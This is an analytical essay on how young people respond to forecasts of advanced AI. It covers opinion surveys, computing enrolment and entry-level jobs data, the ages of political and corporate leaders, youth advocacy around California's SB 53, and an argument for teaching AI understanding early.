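To find out whether evidence changes people's minds, researchers need to ask the same people twice or show different information to randomly chosen groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked the same people twice at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

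Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Gave a probability of 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
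| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The jump in the median exaggerates the change. People chose among ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median answer moved up one range, which counts as 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points. Of the 89 people, 54 kept their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

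People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but that is too few to establish a trend. The newcomers also gained the most confidence, but a one-sided case can raise confidence as easily as a balanced one.

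The audience was unusually concerned even before the talk, when 93% thought reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in the 2024 survey. It was also not a young audience, as only four of the 89 people were undergraduates and 13 were retired. People who left early or disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey, and those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Without a control group or a later survey, the study cannot show how much the arguments caused the change or whether it lasted.

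It is also hard to say whether the audience became better informed. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 when they answered a similar question that did not assume unimpeded companies. The newcomers' estimates were far from that median before the event and further from it afterwards. But the researchers may be wrong, and nobody can check any of these estimates against what happens yet.

### Telling people that AI will arrive soon

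In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults to test whether an earlier date for advanced AI makes people more worried or more eager for government action. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment when the three groups were combined, but earlier dates generally did not increase it more than later ones. The forecasts did not change support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income.

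People who read about rapid development predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes their expectations as essentially unchanged. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found that forecast more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. The result could also be due to chance, since three comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a roughly 14% probability of producing at least one false positive.

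If the four groups were roughly equal, each had about 610 people. A study of that size would usually detect a difference of eight percentage points between two groups, but could easily miss one of three or four. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a nearer date doesn't by itself greatly change public opinion, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. A paragraph in a survey also gives people much less information than weeks of classes.

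Some other experiments have had similarly modest results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that a prompt about AI's long-term effects made no statistically significant difference to whether officials expected AI to be good or bad for the country up to 2100. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labour market, and this reduced their concern rather than increasing it.

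Arntz and colleagues also found that the same information had opposite effects on people's demand for government policies, depending on what they already believed about the future of work. Such effects can cancel out in an average. If a lecture raises support for retraining by ten points in half of a class and lowers it by ten in the other half, the class average will not change.

Age could hide an effect in the same way. A 20-year-old who reads that AI will replace nurses by 2030 may still be able to choose another course, while a 60-year-old may expect to retire first. UC Merced reports Menon and Zhang's results for adults as a whole. If a fifth of the participants were under 30, each group had only about 120 young adults, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 18 points.

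## What young people's choices reveal

Choosing a degree takes more commitment than answering a poll, so students' choices might reveal expectations that polls miss. Fewer American students are enrolling in computing, one of the fields AI has changed most. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) gives preliminary figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects enrolment records from American colleges. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18.4% over two years. Graduate enrolment fell by more than 10% in a year and by 27.1% over two. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose by 0.6%.

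These figures may change when the Clearinghouse publishes its final count in January, because only about 46% of institutions had sent in data (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026). The two-year graduate loss of 27% looks the least secure. *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026) gives a final fall of 14.0% for autumn 2025. Combined with this year's 10.4% fall, that makes a two-year loss of about 23%. The difference probably depends on which universities have reported so far.

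Graduate enrolment is also a poor guide to what young Americans expect, because many graduate students come from abroad. Michigan Public (2026) links part of the drop in computing to a fall in international enrolment after the US government disrupted student visas. KQED reports that the number of international graduate students fell by about 10,000 across all subjects in autumn 2025, while graduate computing lost about 31,000 students. If all 10,000 had come from computing, they would explain only about a third of its loss. However, international enrolment in computing could have fallen by more than 10,000 if it grew in other subjects. New limits on graduate student loans also took effect in 2026.

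The undergraduate figures are more informative. In 2025 the Computing Research Association found that the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9% in the departments it surveyed, while total enrolment fell by 4.1%. Total enrolment understates how quickly new students are turning away from computing, because most enrolled students chose it in earlier years.

### Where the students went

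Health subjects showed the clearest gains. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in health majors rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year colleges in autumn 2026. A year earlier, computing lost about 53,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges, while biology and biomedical science gained nearly 23,000. Undergraduate engineering also grew that year.

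Some students who left computer science may have moved to closely related subjects. Nearly 80,000 students were studying data science or data analytics by autumn 2025, in programmes that have grown quickly since the federal government gave them their own category in 2020. However, Learning News' *Computer science boom peaks as students rethink tech careers* reports that in student profiles analysed by Revelio Labs, a careers data company, the shares of both data science and computer science fell, while those of mechanical engineering, industrial engineering and finance grew. The Clearinghouse counts enrolled students and Revelio measures each subject's share of profiles, so the two sources may cover different people.

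Neither source shows where a particular student went. A college can lose a hundred computing students and gain a hundred nursing students without anyone moving from one field to the other, so researchers have to ask students whether they switched.

Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports on a survey of 3,801 American students, run with the Lumina Foundation in October 2025. Sixteen percent said they had changed their major or field of study because of AI's potential impact, and men were more likely to say so than women (21% versus 12%). Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 47% of students overall, and 70% of technology students, had thought at least a fair amount about making such a change.

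The 16% figure is questionable. The United States has about 16 million undergraduates, so 16% would be about 2.5 million people, almost fifty times the number that four-year computing programmes lost that autumn. Most of the changes must have been between other subjects or offset by students moving into computing, unless many respondents gave AI as the reason for a change they would have made anyway. Gallup also recruited its respondents from a panel that people choose to join.

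The students who switched majors because of AI did not agree about what it would do. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the largest share, 26%, moved to the social sciences, followed by 17% to business and 13% to technology. A student who left computing because AI writes code and one who entered it because AI companies are hiring would both have told Gallup that AI changed their major.

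### Forecasting or following the market

A student may avoid computing without having any view about 2035, simply because few of last year's graduates she knows found work. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1%, which they attribute partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the boom. The pay advantage has also shrunk. In 2016, computer science graduates earned around $19,000 more than mechanical engineering graduates from the same university, but by 2024 Revelio found a gap of less than $10,000.

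The timing suggests that students were mostly following the market. Advertised software jobs peaked in early 2022, and ChatGPT appeared that November. Students who foresaw what AI would do to programming could have avoided the subject from 2023, but enrolment kept growing until 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, quotes the Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei, who notes that students have usually taken a few years to respond to changes in the job market. Enrolment stopped growing about three years after the hiring peak, which fits that usual delay. Mei suspects that publicity about AI may be speeding up the current response.

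Goldman's analysis offers some support for that. Its researchers estimated how exposed more than 180 majors are to AI, based on the jobs recent graduates had taken and how easily AI could automate those jobs. In the 2025–26 academic year, students moved away from the more exposed majors, which they had not done before 2024–25. But these majors include those where hiring has been weakest, so students could have been thinking only about current vacancies.

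Subjects that AI threatens but that still pay well offer a better test, because students following the market would choose them and students who expect AI to do most office work would avoid them. Finance is one such subject, since Goldman rates majors that lead to finance, consulting and law as having elevated risk. Revelio finds that finance has kept growing and now attracts a larger share of students than computer science. These students seem either to be following salaries or to expect AI to affect bankers much later than programmers.

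### Jobs for workers aged 22 to 25

Young people who follow the job market may still be responding to AI, if AI is why young graduates can't find work. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, then compared employment with its level in November 2022.

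Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since 2022 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had grown like the rest, up from 15% fewer in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to help with them. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6%.

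Students' choices cannot have caused this shortfall, because most of those who turned away from computing in 2025 have not graduated yet. Whether AI caused it is disputed. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study that put the decline at 16%, called the AI diagnosis "flawed". The main rival explanation is that the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, which may have led firms that rely on cheap borrowing to stop recruiting. A hiring freeze most hurts people without jobs, many of whom are young.

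In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well such a disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their August update strengthens the reply, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs.

Other results in the same study are less favourable to the AI explanation. Some of the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, although the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. It also shrinks when the researchers adjust for the education each occupation requires. This could be because graduates of all kinds are struggling for some other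 reason, or because AI is best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers say in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet settle the question.

AI probably explains some of the gap, because interest rates alone don't explain the last two years well, but nobody knows whether AI accounts for a fifth of the gap or most of it. A student who left computing because of the weak job market may therefore have responded to AI without making any forecast about it.

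### When changing profession makes sense

Suppose a computing student due to graduate in 2029 is thinking of switching to accountancy, which would delay her graduation by a year, to 2030. The table shows how many years she could work in her profession before 2040 under three simplified assumptions about AI.

| What AI does | Years of work if she stays | Years if she switches | Gain from switching |
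|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces programmers in 2031 but not accountants before 2040 | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| Replaces programmers in 2031 and accountants in 2032 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Replaces neither before 2040 | 11 | 10 | −1 |

If she gives the first case a probability of a and the third a probability of c, her expected gain is 8a − c years. The probability of the second case does not affect this, because she gains nothing by switching if AI comes to do most office work at about the same time.

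A student who expects far more from AI can have less reason to leave computing for accountancy. A student who gives the three cases probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% would gain half a year on average by switching. Another, who is more certain that AI will soon do office work in general, gives them 1%, 90% and 9% and would lose about four days on average.

The move therefore makes sense only if accounting jobs outlast programming jobs by several years. She might expect that because the law requires a qualified person to sign an audit. But one accountant can sign work that used to need ten juniors, and she would be starting as a junior. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' job prospects worsened in occupations based on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Much of a junior accountant's work relies on this kind of knowledge.

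Switching could even leave her worse off in the second case. In the table, AI replaces everyone in a profession at once, but so far firms have adjusted mainly by hiring less. If firms stop recruiting for both professions in 2030 and keep the staff they have, she will keep a programming job she found in 2029 but would qualify as an accountant too late to be hired.

A student who leaves computing only because jobs are scarce today, and who expects AI to change little, may be choosing a bad time. Fewer students are entering the field, so those who stay will compete with fewer graduates. A student who expects AI to take over office work in general has a better reason to choose nursing, provided that robots take longer to learn physical care. Health enrolment has grown, which is consistent with that belief, but health care has also been hiring, so students could equally be responding to the job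 market.

### Leaving university because of AGI

A student convinced that AI will soon do most office work might decide not to finish a degree, since each year of study would use up one of the few years left for an office career. A few students have left university because they expected AGI soon. In August 2025, Forbes described one who had taken permanent leave from MIT because she worried that AGI might kill her before she could graduate, and another who had left Harvard. Both went to work for AI safety organisations.

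Nobody counts such students, but journalists have found only a handful. Even a thousand of them would be about one in 16,000 American undergraduates, far too few to affect the enrolment figures. Many more students say AI is a reason to be at university. In Gallup's survey, 12% named concern about AI's effect on the job market as an important reason for enrolling.

The few who left are unusual in other ways. They attended universities whose students can often find good jobs without a degree, and they already knew people working on AI safety. A student with a job offer she would enjoy anyway might decide that a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 justifies leaving, while one who thinks AGI is more likely than not by then might still stay because she will need the degree if she is wrong.

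## Who will hold the decisions, and when

A student who leaves university at 20 to work on AI safety is betting that the important decisions will be made soon, when nearly everyone making them will be older than she is. Whether she is right depends on when advanced AI arrives and how old people usually are when they gain authority. The table follows four people who are 14, 20, 40 and 60 in 2026.

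| | 2030 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of someone who is 14 in 2026 | 18 | 27 | 38 | 53 |
| Age of someone who is 20 | 24 | 33 | 44 | 59 |
| Age of someone who is 40 | 44 | 53 | 64 | 79 |
| Age of someone who is 60 | 64 | 73 | 84 | 99 |
| Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | no forecast | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of AGI by then, overall | no forecast | about 20% | about 40% | about 60% |

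The last three dates are the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for LEAP's experts, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The bottom row accounts for the 20% chance that it doesn't. 2030 represents a much earlier arrival than most of the panel expects.

### Legislators and heads of government

The US Constitution sets a minimum age of 25 for the House of Representatives, 30 for the Senate and 35 for the presidency. Someone born in 2006 can join the House in 2031 and the Senate in 2036, but will usually have to wait until 2044 to run for president. Even the oldest members of Gen Z will be too young to run for president in 2028.

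Most politicians reach these offices long after they become eligible. When the last Congress began in January 2025, the median age was 57.5 in the House and 64.7 in the Senate, according to Pew Research Center. Baby Boomers held 60 Senate seats, and Millennials held five.

The elections of November 2026 changed the membership of Congress far more than its age. Green and Hunter (2026), in *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*, count 102 new members of the House, the most since 1992, and 21 new senators, the most since 1946. Yet the new Senate will be less than a year younger on average than the previous one was in 2025, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate's Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). If 79 senators stay, their aging by two years raises the average by about 1.6 years. To offset that, the 21 newcomers would have to be, on average,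 seven and a half years younger than their predecessors were in 2025.

Many of the newcomers are also middle-aged. John Larson, a 78-year-old congressman, lost his party's nomination to a 47-year-old challenger (Roll Call, 2026). Gen Z will have at least three members in the new Congress. Melat Kiros, 29, and Michael Alfonso, 26, will join Maxwell Frost, who won his seat in 2022 (NewsRadio WFLA, *Kiros Is First Gen Z Woman Elected To Congress*, 2026).

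*Gen Z and millennials are running for Congress in record numbers* (Contreras, 2026) describes a report by Future Caucus, a non-profit that works with younger politicians. Millennials and Gen Z made up 36.4% of the congressional candidates whose ages were known or could be estimated, up from 23.4% in 2024. By early September, only 21.2% of the Gen Z candidates were still in the race, compared with 44.5% of the Baby Boomers. Part of that gap comes from incumbents, who average 59 and seldom lose primaries. But nearly a third of the Gen Z candidates never qualified for a primary ballot.

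Experience in a state legislature helps challengers reach the general election. Nearly 40% of those who had it did so, compared with 26.2% of those who didn't. Only 1.7% of Gen Z candidates had any, though more young people may soon get it, at least in some states. Maldonado (2026), in *Gen Z is in the House*, reports that Gen Z and Millennials will hold a quarter of the 60 seats in Oregon's lower house from January. State legislators have more influence on AI policy than their rank suggests, because states have passed some of the main American laws on the most advanced models.

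Other countries' parliaments are not much younger. Worldwide, 2.8% of members are 30 or under, and 37.1% of chambers have no members that young, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Youth representation in parliament flatlines for first time in 12 years* (2026). The share rose from 1.6% in 2014 (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2025) but hasn't changed since 2023. Candidate quotas can raise the share faster. Ecuador passed a law in 2022 requiring a quarter of candidates to be young adults, and 13.7% of the members of its parliament are now 30 or under.

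Heads of government are older still. Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026) puts the median age of 186 national leaders at 63. Someone who is 20 now will reach that age in 2069. The youngest leader, Balen Shah of Nepal, is 36 and took office in March 2026 after youth-led protests helped bring down the previous government. A political crisis can shorten the wait by decades, as in Nepal, but very few countries have a leader under 40.

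### The people who run companies

Large companies choose chief executives who are about as old as members of Congress. *Average new CEO age falls to 9-year low*, from Becker's Hospital Review, puts the average age of the heads of 667 large American firms at 57.8 in 2025. New chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all sizes, averaged 54.4, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026). Those in technology, media and telecoms averaged 57.4, older than in any other sector Spencer Stuart compared.

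Boards of directors, which can dismiss a chief executive, are even older. The independent directors of S&P 500 companies are 63.8 years old on average, and only 10% of those who joined a board in 2026 were 50 or under, according to a separate Spencer Stuart survey (2026).

The leaders of the main AI companies are younger than that, though none belongs to Gen Z. Sam Altman of OpenAI is 41, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta 42, Dario Amodei of Anthropic 43, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind 50 and Elon Musk 55. In 2039 Altman will be 54, about the age when a typical S&P 1500 chief executive starts the job. Founders can also stay for a long time. Zuckerberg has run Meta for 22 years, while the technology chief executives who left in 2025 had served an average of 11.3 years. If AGI arrives in 2039, some of the people now competing to build it could still be in charge.

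Starting a company is the quickest way for a young person to gain authority over AI. Low (2026) reports an investment firm's finding that founders of the AI start-ups on its list had a median age of 29 when they began. The list presumably favours companies that did well, so it shows that young founders can succeed, but not how often. A founder decides what her own product does, but a much larger company may control the abilities and rules of the model it is built on.

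### Younger staff and what they can decide

*Tech used to be a mecca for young talent* (Burleigh, 2026) reports figures from Pave, which makes software for managing pay. At large public technology firms, people aged 21 to 25 made up 15% of staff in January 2023 and 6.8% in August 2025. The average age rose from 34.3 to 39.4. If the same people had stayed, it would have risen by only about two and a half years, so the firms must have lost younger staff, hired older people or both. At large private firms, the average rose more slowly, from 35.1 to 36.6.

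AI start-ups follow the same pattern. A study that Burleigh describes found that they employ about 15% fewer entry-level workers than other start-ups and have about a 20% higher share of senior employees. These figures cover the whole industry, and the companies training the most advanced models may differ. But if firms hire fewer 22-year-olds in the late 2020s, fewer people will have ten years' experience of building AI by 2039, when today's 20-year-olds will be 33. The hiring slump could then delay both when a generation starts work and when it gains influence over AI.

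AI safety research is easier to enter. MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, accepts applicants from the age of 18 and requires no previous experience in AI safety. According to MATS, about 80% of its former fellows now work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Doctoral students are probably more typical fellows than 18-year-olds. Young researchers also have limited authority. A 24-year-old can find and publish evidence that a model behaves deceptively, but the company decides whether to delay the model's release.

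The US government employs few young people in any field. Federal News Network (2026) reports that 7.9% of federal staff are under 30, down from 8.9% a year earlier. OPM, the government's personnel office, puts the share outside government at about 22%. Late in 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force to recruit 1,000 people, mainly engineers and AI specialists early in their careers. By comparison, the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. By May 2026 Tech Force had brought in 10 people, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The government had pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers the year before.

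Those who do join will work near senior officials but have little power themselves. Fellows serve for one or two years on teams led by experienced managers from private companies (ClearanceJobs, 2026). The teams report directly to the top of an agency, so a 25-year-old could shape how a department uses AI if its head listens. She would probably leave before the department had finished acting on her advice.

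### Encode and California's AI law

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, in July 2020, when she was 15. Its best-documented success is SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee names Encode as one of its three sponsors. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that propose it or lead the campaign for it.

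The law covers the few well-funded companies that train the most powerful models. According to Encode, they must publish information about their safety procedures and risk evaluations, and report major safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers. This gives the staff discussed above, such as junior engineers, some influence even without a vote on what the company does next.

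Encode had help in passing SB 53, and the bill faced opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more ambitious bill that Encode also sponsored. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists two technology trade groups among SB 53's opponents and says the state's Chamber of Commerce would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), the two New York legislators welcomed the signing and urged their state to act on a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which later became law.

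It is hard to judge how much of this would have happened without Encode, since Wiener and two other sponsors also wanted the law. The law's direct effect may also be modest. Revanur told Qureshi (2026) that many companies were already submitting safety plans voluntarily, and that the real gain was building states' ability to regulate quickly if the federal government doesn't. Encode also takes credit for a provision in a 2025 defence law under which only the president can order a nuclear launch, whatever an AI system recommends. That is the group's own account of its influence, unlike the committee records on SB 53, which come from the legislature.

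A teenager founded Encode, but it is a weaker example of youth power than that suggests. It began as a network of unpaid students and, according to Qureshi, struggled to turn their energy into results. It then built a coalition of groups that already had something at stake, including family-minded conservatives, actors and mothers whose children had died after using AI companions. It gained influence by working with people of all ages and learning how legislatures work.

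Five years and two months passed between Encode's founding and the signing of SB 53. A 15-year-old who started a similar group today and moved at the same pace would see a first major law in early 2032. She might be quicker because far more legislators now care about AI, but the opposition is also better funded. Revanur mentions one campaign fund with $125 million to spend against AI regulation.

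### Young people as voters

Voting gives young people a say without a job or a campaign, but many do not vote. CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, estimates that about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 29 voted in the 2026 midterm elections (*Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years*, 2026). This early estimate is based on polling and has a margin of error of two points. Turnout is higher in presidential elections. Searles (2026) gives 39% for 2016, 50% for 2020 and 47% for 2024.

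An estimated 55% of eligible Americans aged 30 and over voted in 2026, about twice the 27% turnout among those under 30. Stetkiewicz and Searles put the number of eligible voters under 30 at nearly 50 million, so 27% turnout means they cast about 13 million votes. Those votes were 11% of the total, which was therefore about 120 million, out of roughly 245 million eligible voters. The turnout and the share come from different polls, so the older group's true rate could be several points higher or lower.

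Even with low turnout, young voters can decide close elections when most of them favor the same party. In House races, they preferred Democrats by 66% to 31%. If they had split evenly, the Democrats' national margin would have been almost four points smaller, enough to change the result in close districts.

But young voters gave the winners little instruction about AI. When pollsters asked them for the country's top three issues, 52% chose the economy and jobs and 42% chose health care. The only other issues that at least a fifth chose were the war in Iran, immigration, education and climate change. Some who chose jobs may have been thinking of AI, but a new member of Congress could not tell from the result. Most of today's 14-year-olds will first be able to vote in a national election in November 2030. If AGI arrived that year, they would have had no earlier chance to help choose the people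 overseeing it.

### Which generation would be in charge

If voters and boards keep choosing leaders of the same ages as now, we can estimate how old future leaders are today. The typical head of government is 63, so the typical one in 2050 is about 39 today. The table gives the current age of the typical future holder of each post.

| | 2030 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the US House | 54 | 45 | 34 | 19 |
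| US senator | 61 | 52 | 41 | 26 |
| Head of government | 59 | 50 | 39 | 24 |
| Chief executive of a large US company | 54 | 45 | 34 | 19 |
| Independent director of an S&P 500 company | 60 | 51 | 40 | 25 |

If AGI arrives in 2030, people who are now in their fifties and early sixties will make most of the decisions. Gen Z will be 18 to 33, and will mostly vote, protest, work for AI companies or compete with AI for work. In 2039 the typical leader will be someone who is now about 45 to 52. Today's 20-year-olds will be 33, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's figures imply that people aged 31 to 40 hold about 16% of the world's parliamentary seats. Their generation will include some legislators and many experienced engineers and officials, but they will mostly live with decisions other people made.

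If advanced AI arrived in 2050, the decisions would fall mainly to Millennials. Gen Z will be 38 to 53 by then, old enough to run some governments and companies and to fill most of the senior jobs just below the top. Today's teenagers and people in their twenties would not clearly be in charge until the 2065 date.

LEAP's median answers therefore give roughly a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2050, while people older than Gen Z still hold most of the top posts. They give another 20% chance that it arrives in the following 15 years, when Gen Z would be taking over. The 40% figure may be too low, because forecasting panels have tended to underestimate AI's technical progress. It may also be too low because LEAP's dates are for when its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

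The arrival of AGI would also be only the start of the transition. If it came in 2039 and institutions took 20 years to adjust, today's 20-year-old would be 53 by the end. She would spend the early years carrying out her elders' policies and the later years replacing those that could still be changed. A parliament can change a tax on AI companies or a retraining scheme every year. It would find it much harder to take back control of an army that already depends on AI, or to break up a company that had become richer than the state, so a generation that came to power in the 2050s might never be able to reverse earlier decisions on such matters.

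## The argument for early understanding

Today's young people may inherit decisions about AI that they cannot reverse, which is a reason to help them understand AI before older people make those decisions. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Young people will live with the consequences of advanced AI for longer than anyone now in charge.
2. They will make some of the important decisions about it, or limit what others can decide.
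3. Good decisions need an understanding that takes years to build.
4. Most young people do not have that understanding yet.
5. Adults should therefore help them to gain it now.

Hirabayashi and colleagues come closest to the argument's first premise when they argue that Harvard should help students find meaning in their education, because many expect AI to outperform people within their own lifetimes. Eynon (2025), a professor at Oxford, supports the second premise in *Digital literacy on the curriculum is an opportunity*. She wants schools to equip young people to shape the future with AI as well as to use it.

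India's Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) relies on the third premise. Under *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence*, its curriculum for classes 3 to 8, children spend three years learning to find patterns and break problems into steps before they study AI in class 6. CBSE also defends the fourth premise. Its webinar for schools, *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence, Classes 3–8*, said that students already use AI with "very low awareness" of what it is or how it works. An independent review in England reached a similar view, according to Computing at School's *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* (2026). The argument's conclusion appears in the AILit Framework, a guide to teaching AI literacy from the European Commission and the OECD, which says that young people need guidance to keep control over how AI shapes their lives.

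These educators mostly use "understanding" to mean knowing how AI works, when to trust it and how to use it fairly. Someone deciding what to study or how to regulate AI companies also needs to anticipate AI's effects. A pupil could get full marks on a test about bias and privacy and still have no idea whether AI will be doing a junior accountant's work in 2030. Evidence that pupils lack AI literacy therefore doesn't show that they lack foresight, and teaching them AI literacy may not improve their foresight.

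### How well the premises hold up

The first premise, that young people will live with advanced AI for longer, follows almost directly from life expectancy. An American aged 16 can expect to live for over 60 more years, and one aged 60 for a little over 20. But living with a change for longer doesn't always mean suffering more from it. A 50-year-old bookkeeper with a mortgage may lose more from automation than a 16-year-old who can still choose another career.

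The premise also applies more strongly to younger children. The instructor whose classroom account appeared earlier, who writes as dvd, describes a student who worried that people younger than her, like her ten-year-old cousin, relied too much on AI. The college students felt that they had learned the right things at school before chatbots arrived, while today's ten-year-olds were using AI for their maths homework. A newborn will live with the consequences for longer still, but nobody proposes to teach newborns about AI, because their parents look after their interests. Bearing the consequences is a reason for somebody to understand AI, but only the second premise gives a reason why it should be the young people themselves.

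On the second premise, the ages at which people usually gain authority suggest that Gen Z will vote, work for AI companies and advise officials long before many of its members are in charge. This is reason to expect Gen Z to "limit what others can decide", but not to expect teenagers to steer the transition.

The third premise is true of only some knowledge. It takes years to become comfortable with probability, to learn how companies and legislatures make decisions, or to write enough software to judge what a coding agent has done. Sneha Revanur's group needed five years to help pass its first major AI law. But learning what the best current model can do takes an afternoon, and the knowledge may be out of date within months. Learning something early can even be a handicap, as it was for dvd's students, who formed their idea of chatbots around the time of GPT-4 and then hardly revised it.

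The fourth premise is probably true, but it applies to nearly everyone. Experts and superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on tests, and the surveys do not establish that young adults forecast worse than their parents. If lack of foresight is the problem, that is a reason to teach people of all ages. The best reason to begin with the young is that they are already in classrooms.

### Power and time

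The second and third premises are in tension. If useful understanding takes five years to build and AGI arrives in 2030, a girl who is 16 in 2026 will be 20, with little authority, and will still be learning. If AGI instead arrives in 2065, she will be 55 and might be running a ministry, but she will have had 39 years to watch AI develop. Her school lessons from 2026 would help her about as little as a computing lesson from 1987 helps an official today.

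Early teaching seems to matter most if AGI arrives between those extremes. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance that it will come between 2039 and 2050, when she will be 29 to 40. By then she could have some influence, and she would have had less time to learn from events than if AGI came later.

One reply is that she has to make decisions long before she has authority. She will choose a course at about 18, vote for the first time in 2028 and perhaps turn down an employer or join a campaign soon afterwards. A degree commits her to several years of study, and whether she should switch from computing to accountancy depends on how soon AI might affect each profession. The reply is convincing for personal choices but weaker for elections, since one vote rarely changes a result and many candidates say little about AI, though they might say more if young voters asked.

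The reply also changes what adults should teach. If the important decision is 18 months away, an understanding that takes five years to develop will come too late. A 16-year-old would benefit more from a few weeks of learning how to judge claims about AI and jobs than from the first stage of a long programme.

A second reply is that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and it would be worse for schools to start too late than too early. Starting too early would take up some hours that pupils could have spent on something else, but if AGI arrives while schools are still waiting, pupils can't get back the years they could have used to prepare.

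The strength of this reply depends on how much the teaching achieves. Suppose a course takes 60 hours, and that making one important decision better because of it would be worth 600 hours of a pupil's time. The course is then worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of making that difference. Using LEAP's rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and counting only decisions that AGI makes important, we get:

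- If the course has a 50% chance of improving the decision, the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and the course is worthwhile.
- If it has a 10% chance, the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, and it is not.

A course that changes nobody's decisions is a waste of time no matter when AGI arrives, so uncertainty about dates cannot justify it. The second reply therefore depends on the first, because there must be some decision that a young person could make better. Lessons that would be useful even if AGI never came, such as probability and weighing evidence, are also easier to justify.

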